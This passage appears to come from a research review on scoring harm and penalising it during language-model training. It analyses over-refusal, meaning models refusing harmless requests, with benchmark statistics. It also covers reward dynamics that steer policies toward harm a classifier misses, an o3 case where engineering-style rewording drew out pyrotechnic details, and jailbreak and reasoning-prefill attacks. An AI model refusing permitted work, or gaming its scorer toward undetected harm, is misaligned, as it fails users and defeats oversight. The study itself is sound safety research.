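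### Where annotators disagree

The labels are least reliable near the boundary. In *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues had three people judge each answer in the test set for another open moderation model, also called WildGuard. The raters' agreement was 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful and 0.72 on whether it was a refusal, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's labels matched the majority vote on 82% of harm judgements and 95% of refusal judgements. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports much lower agreement, 0.24, for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item.

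Language models that replace human annotators also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that any two model annotators disagree on 10–20% of the examples in BeaverTails, a common safety dataset, even when both models come from the same family.

Some disagreement between raters comes from gaps in their instructions. When Mu and colleagues asked people to rank responses about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Other disagreement reflects real differences between people. Earlier research cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that raters' individual habits and moral values predict their safety labels better than their demographic group does. Group membership still matters, though, as *ModelCitizens*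 (2025) finds that people outside a targeted group both overlook harm that members recognise and see harm where members see none.

A majority vote hides these differences, but Qwen3Guard, a family of models from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for disputed cases. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) reported that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a classifier pass borderline cases it had previously flagged. They used this effect to train a strict and a loose classifier on each half of the data, then applied both to the other half. Where the two classifiers disagreed, they labelled the example "controversial".

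How a developer treats the "controversial" label can matter more than which model they choose. Accuracy is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harm that is caught. With controversial prompts counted as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8 on one from OpenAI. With the same prompts counted as safe, it scored 76.0 and 81.3. The two benchmarks evidently use different thresholds for harm, so no single setting suits both.

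### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

A word list takes almost no compute to run, less than any other scorer, and needs only the text as input. It also identifies the exact tokens at fault, which suits the unlikelihood loss. But it can't distinguish an attack from a quotation of one, and it misses any harm expressed in ordinary words.

Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API are small networks trained on labelled comments. They can take account of word order and phrasing, and they score a text in one pass through the network. The comments usually come from people's online discussions, so the classifiers have not learned to recognise a chatbot's calm instructions for a crime.

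Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge conversations. They take more compute to run (the open ones that the Qwen Team compared have 0.6 to 27 billion parameters), but they can use the policy and the preceding conversation as input. WildGuard covers 13 kinds of risk and also detects refusals, because a harm score alone doesn't show when a model has refused a harmless question. Its training data includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen3Guard's developers likewise paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake. One version of Qwen3Guard judges each token as the text is generated, so it could also supply the token labels needed for a loss on given text.

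Newer guard models are more accurate on the usual benchmarks. In the Qwen Team's tests on English answers, the average F1 score was 70.7 for Llama Guard 3, 79.9 for WildGuard and 82.0 for the smallest Qwen3Guard. The last figure favours Qwen3Guard, because the team used whichever treatment of controversial cases scored higher on each benchmark.

Error rates are higher on harder tests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five scorers on two kinds of statement about social groups. The harmless statements resembled hate speech, for instance because they quoted it to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives the percentage of harmless statements flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful statements missed.

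| Scorer | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53 / 61 | 4 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52 / 42 | 44 / 52 | 58 / 19 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26 / 9 | 29 / 63 | 20 / 77 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61 / 1 | 69 / 16 | 57 / 40 |

The word list raised no false alarms in Hindi only because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the text it was checking, so it never matched anything. A low false-alarm rate is only useful if the scorer also catches harm. PolyGuard, another guard model, caught almost all the English hate but also flagged most of the harmless statements.

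These rates don't predict the errors in an ordinary training run, because the test cases were deliberately difficult and the guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The authors also have ties to a company that develops the kind of detection they recommend. Still, native speakers separated the same statements reliably better than the scorer in 51 of 55 scorer-language pairs. Larger guard models were clearly better than a small one in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or Hindi, so a scorer's average across languages would hide its weakest ones.

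### Grading against written rules

A general language model can also score replies, with the policy in its prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method splits the policy into narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, because Mu and colleagues observed that models answer these more accurately than they rate a reply against a long policy.

The first step is to assign each request one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice call for a hard refusal, in which the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. Someone who wants to harm themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings but gives no methods. Harmless requests call for compliance, even if they involve sensitive subjects, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

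A grader model then judges a list of yes-or-no propositions about the reply: that it refuses, that it is judgemental, that it contains disallowed content, and so on. There are 15 propositions for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for compliance. The probability that the grader gives to "yes" is the feature for that proposition. Rules group the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five classes sum to one. The total reward is

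$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are the proposition and class probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights.

In one variant, Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical, and −1 for disallowed. Suppose a user asks for malware. The grader rates a refusal as 80% ideal and 20% acceptable, which adds 0.87 to its reward. It rates a reply containing working code as 90% disallowed and 10% unacceptable, which subtracts 0.93. If the helpfulness scores are 0.2 for the refusal and 1.5 for the code, the totals are 1.07 and 0.57, so the refusal scores only 0.5 higher.

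The main method instead learns the weights from ranked replies. For each pair in which reply $a$ should beat reply $b$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\bigr)$$

so it reaches zero only when the better reply leads by at least 1. The malware pair has a loss of 0.5, and fitting would adjust the weights to widen the gap. With about 20 weights, fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. A model writes the ranked replies, and people label only 518 examples, which the researchers use to refine the grader's prompts.

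Grading takes a lot of compute. At 15 questions per rollout, a run the size of Lee and colleagues' (76,800 rollouts) would need more than a million judgements. The grader also has to be a capable model. Across four model sizes, from smallest to largest, average accuracy on the propositions was 44% (worse than guessing), 68%, 75% and 94%.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on human safety ratings. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them.

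| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Although models trained with rule-based rewards were thus slightly less safe than those trained on human ratings, they refused far fewer harmless requests. This evaluation included only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal, but safety was also slightly lower in a test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2 classified 95.2% of the replies as safe after training with rule-based rewards, compared with 98.8% after training on human ratings.

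The comparison depends heavily on the quality of the human data. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the annotators had supplied too few examples of refusals that deserved a low rating. The researchers added more of these examples and retrained the model. So the result partly reflects how hard it is to collect balanced ratings, a problem that written rules largely avoid. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says that the company has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, and warns that a biased grader could amplify biases in the model it trains.

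### When most penalties fall on harmless text

Even an accurate scorer can penalise more harmless outputs than harmful ones, because harmful outputs are rare. If 2% of 100,000 rollouts are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful rollouts and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones will flag 1,800 harmful rollouts and 2,940 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 harmful rollouts | 1,800 | 200 |
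| 98,000 harmless rollouts | 2,940 | 95,060 |

Only 1,800 of the 4,740 penalties, or 38%, go to harmful rollouts. If the false alarms are scattered at random, they mostly add noise, and the average update pushes against harm because a harmful rollout is 30 times as likely as a harmless one to receive a penalty. But classifiers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. If all 2,940 false alarms fell on one subject that made up 5% of the harmless rollouts, the policy would receive a penalty 60% of the time it wrote harmlessly about that subject, and would learn to avoid it.

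The share of correct penalties also falls as training succeeds. If harm drops to 0.2% of rollouts and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it flags 180 harmful outputs and 2,994 harmless ones, so fewer than 6% of penalties fall on harm. Welbl and colleagues found in practice that, after strong measures against toxicity, human raters considered most of the texts that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

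Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. If the classifier in the original example then caught 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones, 83% of the penalties would be correct, but it would miss 600 harmful outputs instead of 200. Training can steer the policy towards the kinds of harm the classifier misses.

### Dialect and identity

False alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of text, and one well-documented kind is harmless text by or about minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. One method, which steers the model's internal state with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned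 English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method at its strongest setting, the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and words for minority groups appear in many toxic comments because those groups are frequent targets. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports the first part of this explanation. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

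Welbl and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a model only on documents that Perspective API rated as very unlikely to be toxic. The model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about or by marginalised groups. Of its outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay".

These two studies filtered data or outputs, fine-tuned on non-toxic text, or steered generation, but neither put a penalty in the reward. A penalty relies on the same kinds of label and classifier, so it would probably have a similar bias, and reinforcement learning would apply that bias repeatedly.

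Guard models haven't clearly solved this problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, with controversial cases counted as unsafe, the figures were 68% and 44%. Both models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

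The absolute rates are high because these sentences had already triggered at least one cruder filter. The gaps may partly reflect content, since pornographic sites use many of the same words. However, two annotators would have kept 91% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500, which suggests many false alarms, though the sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed.

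*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on how reward models score dialect. It took reward models used in preference training and tested them on matched texts in African American Language and mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, frequently gave those texts lower scores, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect. Training on such a reward would push a policy away from the dialect even without a harm penalty.

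### What one output cannot show

Some errors would remain even if the labels were perfect, because the text of an output doesn't determine whether it is harmful. An explanation of how a burglar opens a lock is the same text whether the reader is a locksmith or a thief. The prompt sometimes reveals the user's purpose, but users can lie about it. During training, the developer has to decide how the policy should treat everyone who might send that prompt.

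The same words can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats". The message is a warning sign if it comes from an unknown adult, but harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise. A scorer that receives only the message must give it the same score in both cases. Guard models can take a whole conversation as input, which helps if the conversation contains the relevant facts.

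Harm can also be spread over many outputs. Sabadin and colleagues review research that describes the grooming of children as a gradual process of praise, small talk, shared personal details and growing isolation, in which most messages would look innocent on their own. Similarly, a user can split a dangerous project into ordinary technical questions and ask them in separate conversations. If the scorer judges each rollout separately, every answer can earn full reward even though together the answers give instructions that the policy forbids.

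Improving the classifier cannot remove errors caused by missing information about the situation in which a text is written. Suppose that a text causes harm in 5% of the situations where a model might write it. A scorer that receives only the text is wrong 95% of the time if it flags the text and 5% of the time if it passes it, so its error on that text cannot fall below 5% without more information about the situation. Scoring programs is also limited by Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether running it will ever produce a given harmful effect. A scorer can still judge many programs correctly, but any scorer that always returns a verdict will be wrong about some of them.

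## Setting the penalty against helpfulness

Once developers have a harm score, they must decide how much helpfulness to give up for less harm. If the penalty is too weak, the policy keeps giving dangerous answers that score well for helpfulness. If it is too strong, the policy refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is known as over-refusal. The balance depends on the formula that combines the helpfulness score R with the harm score C.

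Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the policy samples three replies, each with scores between 0 and 1. The table shows each reply's total reward when the penalty is subtracted, R − λC, for three values of the weight λ, and when the reward is multiplied by one minus the penalty, R(1 − C).

| Reply | R | C | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −4.50 | 0.09 |
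| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Subtracting the harm score

With λ at 0.3, the harmful answer scores highest, at 0.63 against 0.57 for partial help, because its extra helpfulness outweighs the penalty. With λ at 1, partial help scores highest. With λ at 6, the penalty for partial help's small harm score is 0.6, which is enough to put the refusal ahead. Partial help scores highest for any λ between 0.375 and 5.

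A λ in that range can still fail on other prompts, because the same λ applies to all of them. Suppose another user asks how to kill a Python process, and the harm classifier gives a full answer (R 0.9) a harm score of 0.3 because it contains the word "kill". A refusal with the same scores as before has a higher net score than that answer once λ exceeds about 2.7. A λ of 3 therefore gives the right result on the dangerous request but causes over-refusal on the harmless one.

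Subtracting the penalty also rules out some compromises. If the partial help had scored 0.5 for both helpfulness and harm, it would lose to the harmful answer whenever λ was below 1, and to the refusal whenever λ was above 0.8. No value of λ would give it the highest score, so raising λ would move the policy straight from the harmful answer to the refusal.

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, training improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse in GPT-4's evaluations than the adjustable weight in their method, Safe RLHF. Their harm scores have no fixed range, so these weights aren't comparable with those in the example. Rule-based rewards also add weighted scores, but fit the weights to ranked replies.

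### A limit on average harm

In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses a limit on harm, and training adjusts λ, the weight on the penalty, to meet it. The method needs separate data to score helpfulness and harm, so annotators label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

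With a harm limit $d$, the aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called the multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\bigr)$$

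Training alternates between the two parts. It updates the policy with the current λ, then updates λ according to a moving average $\bar C$ of recent harm scores:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d)$$

Here α is a learning rate. The multiplier grows while average harm is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. The penalty therefore weakens once the model is safe enough, which should help prevent over-refusal.

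The example shows how this can become unstable. Suppose the limit is 0.2, α is 1, and the policy switches at once to whichever reply scores highest, with no averaging over earlier steps. Starting from λ = 0.3, the policy gives the harmful answer, and two updates raise λ to 0.48. Partial help now scores highest, and because its harm score of 0.1 is below the limit, λ starts to fall. After six more updates λ is 0.371, just under the 0.375 needed for partial help to score highest, so the policy returns to the harmful answer. The cycle then repeats, and the policy gives the harmful answer about one time in seven. A real policy changes gradually, which should make the swings smoother.

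Even without swings, a limit on average harm permits some harmful answers. In the example, the best policy under the constraint gives the harmful answer one time in eight and partial help the rest of the time. Its average harm is exactly 0.2, and its average helpfulness is 0.64, compared with 0.60 for a policy that always gives partial help. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every reply, but replaced it with a limit on average harm because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every reply.

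Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts still fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human annotators, and human raters found the final model more helpful than the original. The multiplier can explain only part of this improvement, because each round also used new preference data and retrained scorers, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers' attacks on the model.

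*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later applied the same multiplier update to models that handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that keep the set-up but replace the limit on average harm. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. SafeDPO solves a similar problem with a supervised loss instead of reinforcement learning.

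### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that constantly adjusting the multiplier makes training unstable and meets the limit only on average over the run. They argue this mostly from theory and measure little of the instability directly. Their alternative keeps λ fixed and penalises only the part of average harm that exceeds the limit:

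$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\bigr)$$

In the example, with λ at 6 and the limit at 0.2, a policy that always gives partial help pays no penalty, because its harm of 0.1 is below the limit. It scores 0.6, against 0.1 for a policy that always refuses, whereas refusal scored higher under plain subtraction with the same λ. Any λ above 0.375 leads to the same best policy, so the developer doesn't need to find a precise value. But the best policy again gives the harmful answer one time in eight, because the limit still applies to average harm. Pandit and colleagues chose to limit the average because they expect a limit on every reply to make training brittle.

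They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For rewards of up to 1 and an excess of at most 0.05, λ must be at least 20. The proof in fact requires the average reward to be non-negative. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, λ must be twice as large. The guarantee covers only harm that the classifier recognises.

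Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment. With λ at 30, every reply in their test fell within the harm limit, but many safe replies became much less helpful. With λ between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training, stayed above the limit. The theory sets no upper bound on λ, so it does not explain the loss of helpfulness. This loss probably occurs because, whenever average harm exceeds the limit, a λ of 30 makes the harm term dominate the update, and refusing is an easy way to reduce harm.

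They also replaced the harm scorer. To separate the two changes, they trained a model with each combination, and human evaluators judged its replies.

| Harm scorer | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty above limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

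Changing the scorer raised the share of safe replies more than changing the formula did, whichever change came first. The test prompts and the new scorer's training data both came from the researchers' own collection, so the comparison may favour that scorer.

According to Pandit and colleagues, the old scorer's main weakness is that it learns partly from rankings. When two answers are both safe, the ranking still raises the harm score of the slightly worse one. As more answers are compared, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of safety labels, and in a simplified calculation five answers were enough to push a safe one over the boundary into unsafe. In one case, the old scorer rated a reply unsafe even though the reply called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it.

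On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the old scorer flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and the new one flagged 22. The old scorer was right only 58% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported for their own scorers. The two teams may have set up their tests differently.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores a reply's helpfulness, another scores its safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. With safety written as 1 − C, this is R(1 − C), the last column of the first table. Partial help scores 0.54, against 0.10 for the refusal and 0.09 for the harmful answer. The answer about the Python process would score 0.63, so a moderate false alarm would no longer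 make refusing the better choice.

Multiplying out R(1 − C) gives R − RC. This is the same as subtracting a penalty λC with λ set to the reply's own helpfulness, R, so the more helpful a harmful reply is, the larger its penalty.

The formula has no λ to set, but the trade-off now depends on how the two models scale their scores. In the example, the refusal beats the harmful answer by only 0.01. If the harmful answer had a harm score of 0.85, its reward would be 0.135, higher than the refusal's. OpenAI's scoring reduces this risk in two ways. Severe or definite violations get a safety score of zero, which makes the whole reward zero, while borderline violations get intermediate scores. A good refusal can score far above 0.1 for helpfulness, because the helpfulness model also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative.

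The researchers mainly criticise refusal training for depending too much on how a user words a request. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, for technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. It gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

Safe-completions training starts with supervised examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. It then uses reinforcement learning with the product reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required a refusal whenever a user asked for instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. The model should still refuse if the user states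 a clear intent to cause harm.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions version was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2.

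Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completions replies safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for safe-completions. They judged the safe-completions reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

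GPT-5's mistakes were also less severe than o3's. Among unsafe replies to prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. But in that experiment OpenAI changed the supervised examples as well as the reward, and it didn't test a version with a subtracted penalty. The results therefore support safe-completions training as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the product.

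Other researchers have tried to replace bare refusals with more useful replies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Keeping replies away from the filter's threshold

The formulas so far assume that users see every reply, but many developers also run a filter that blocks replies whose harm score reaches a threshold. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training should take the filter into account, because a filter makes most of its mistakes near the threshold. A policy that lowers its harm scores just enough to pass will produce many borderline replies, and the filter will wrongly block some and pass others.

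In this model, a reply that passes the filter is worth R − C to the user and to society, where C is its harm score. A blocked reply is worth −k(1 − C), where k is the value lost by blocking a safe reply and 1 − C is the probability that the reply was safe. With R fixed at 0.6, k at 1 and the threshold at 0.5, a reply is worth 0.5 when its harm score is 0.1, but only 0.11 at 0.49. Its value drops to −0.49 at 0.51, just above the threshold, then rises to −0.1 at 0.9, where the filter is probably right to block it.

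Their method, Boundary Guidance, turns this idea into a simpler reward:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} R - C & \text{if } C < 0.5 \\ R + C & \text{if } C \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The training reward differs in important ways from the original value function, although Ball and Haupt describe the two as the same up to constants. In the running example, the value function gives partial help 0.5, the refusal 0.1 and the harmful answer −0.1, while the training reward raises the harmful answer to 1.8 and leaves the other two unchanged. It includes the harmful answer's full helpfulness, even though no user would see the answer, and adds its harm score as a bonus. If the helpfulness model rates harmful answers highly, this reward encourages blatantly harmful answers and relies on the filter to catch them.

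The measured results were nevertheless mostly good. Ball and Haupt trained four small open models with GRPO, using 7,880 ordinary, harmful and jailbreak prompts and Llama Guard 2 as the filter. They also tested a version using only the filter's score, C, with a reward of −C when C was below 0.5 and −(1 − C) when it was above. GPT-4.1 rated the output of each model and filter together. Each cell gives helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4, followed by harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 3.

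| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Filter score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell in all four models, and helpfulness stayed about the same or rose slightly. When trained without the helpfulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, but the larger ones did not. Perhaps the larger models already answered ordinary questions well enough to get a good safety score without refusing.

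On prompts that the filter flagged as unsafe, a third version rewarded replies for being more obviously harmful, in the hope that the filter would block them. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all four. For the largest model, the number of blocked replies on 1,000 test prompts rose from 33 to 305, but the filter still let some of the new harmful replies through.

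Ball and Haupt only partly tested the central claim. They compared their models with the untrained versions but not with models trained under an ordinary harm penalty, so the benefit of avoiding the threshold remains unclear. They also rated every model with its filter in place, so a policy trained this way could be more dangerous than its scores suggest if someone ran it without the filter.

### Measuring over-refusal

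A harm benchmark can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Over-refusal benchmarks therefore use harmless prompts that look dangerous and count how many the model declines. XSTest has 250 such prompts, including questions like the one about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts that a model should refuse. OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 80,000 harmless prompts. Language models produced these by rewriting harmful requests into safe ones that look similar, and about 1,000 of them form a harder subset.

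Published rates depend on the model and the prompts. On XSTest, human raters found that the Safe RLHF model responded correctly to 221 of the 250 harmless prompts (88%) and 179 of the 200 harmful ones (90%). The model that Pandit and colleagues trained scored 225 (90%) and 191 (96%). Training can shift these rates considerably. Mu and colleagues found that human safety ratings led to many more refusals of harmless requests than rule-based rewards did.

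Many papers combine the two rates into one score, which can be misleading. Pandit and colleagues give the harmless prompts a weight of 0.7 and the harmful ones 0.3, so a model would score 0.7 by answering everything and 0.3 by refusing everything. Counting refusals is also a poor measure of the quality of the answers. A vague safe completion may be no more useful than a refusal to someone with a harmless question, even though the benchmark counts it as compliance.

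### Exploring unsafe interpretations before answering

Over-refusal often happens because a prompt has both a harmful and a harmless reading. A reasoning model could consider both before it answers, but Kim and Kumar (2026) found in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that current open models seldom do. They gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored the reasoning and the final answers separately. Most of the reasoning stayed safe throughout, and when it became harmful, the answer was usually harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that the reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

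The SEAR method rewards harmful reasoning and a safe answer within the same rollout. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the reasoning is its harm score, capped at 0.3 to discourage extreme content, and the reward for the answer is one minus its harm score. On a harmless prompt, the reward is a helpfulness score for the whole rollout. In the paper's example of a blackmail request, the model starts to work through the steps, recognises that it should not help, and refuses. This practice is meant to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

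When Kim and Kumar added the reward for reasoning to the reward for the answer and applied the sum to the whole rollout, the answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning grew more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. When they then left out rollouts whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful. Training worked as intended only when the reasoning tokens received the reasoning reward and the answer tokens received the answer reward, with separate GRPO advantages.

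For the final comparison, Kim and Kumar measured both safety under two kinds of jailbreak attack and compliance on three sets of harmless prompts, including XSTest. They combined the two rates with a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Same starting model, both rewards on the whole rollout | 0.910 |
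| TARS, an earlier method, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
| Same starting model, reward for the answer only | 0.892 |

Kim and Kumar report that SEAR had the lowest over-refusal among the models they compared. The combined score of 0.930 doesn't establish this on its own, because the compliance rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 100%, depending on the safety rate. SEAR also withstood an attack that replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. Under this attack, its answers to one set of harmful prompts averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answers. That gain may be partly inflated, because the same moderation service supplied the harm scores for training and for this test.

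The experiments used one small model, with weights averaged over four training runs. They don't show that the reasoning has to be harmful in order to help, and Kim and Kumar suggest that other kinds of exploration may work better. A developer using SEAR would probably have to hide the reasoning from users, since it can contain the instructions left out of the answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to push reasoning in the opposite direction. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on safety prompts, using a general-purpose reward model. They measured its uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning often changes course. This uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.09 on unsafe prompts but barely changed on mathematics problems, from 3.12 to 3.00. The model thus explored less when a prompt was unsafe,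 and its score on the AIR-Bench safety benchmark rose from 0.26 to 0.66.

Jia and colleagues regard the reduced exploration as a benefit, whereas Kim and Kumar see a lack of exploration as a cause of over-refusal. The results don't contradict each other, because AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests, and Jia and colleagues did not test harmless ones. Some of the safety gain could therefore have come with more over-refusal.

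## What happens to harm the classifier misses

A classifier's accuracy is usually an average over a fixed set of labelled examples. During training, however, the classifier scores the policy's own outputs, which change with every update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark accuracy can be misleading for this reason. The penalty makes the harm that the classifier recognises rarer, so the harm it misses becomes a larger share of what remains. The unchanged classifier may then catch a much smaller proportion of harmful outputs than it did on the benchmark.

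Suppose 10% of a policy's rollouts are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those. The table shows two possible results of training. In both, the penalty reduces the odds of a recognised harmful output, relative to a harmless one, to a tenth of what they were. In the first, the odds of a missed harmful output halve, because the missed outputs resemble the recognised ones and depend on the same weights. In the second, those odds triple, because the missed outputs are helpful and receive no penalty.

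| | Before training | Missed harm falls too | Missed harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rollouts | 90.0% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Recognised harm | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Missed harm | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Missed harm as a share of all harm | 10% | 36% | 77% |

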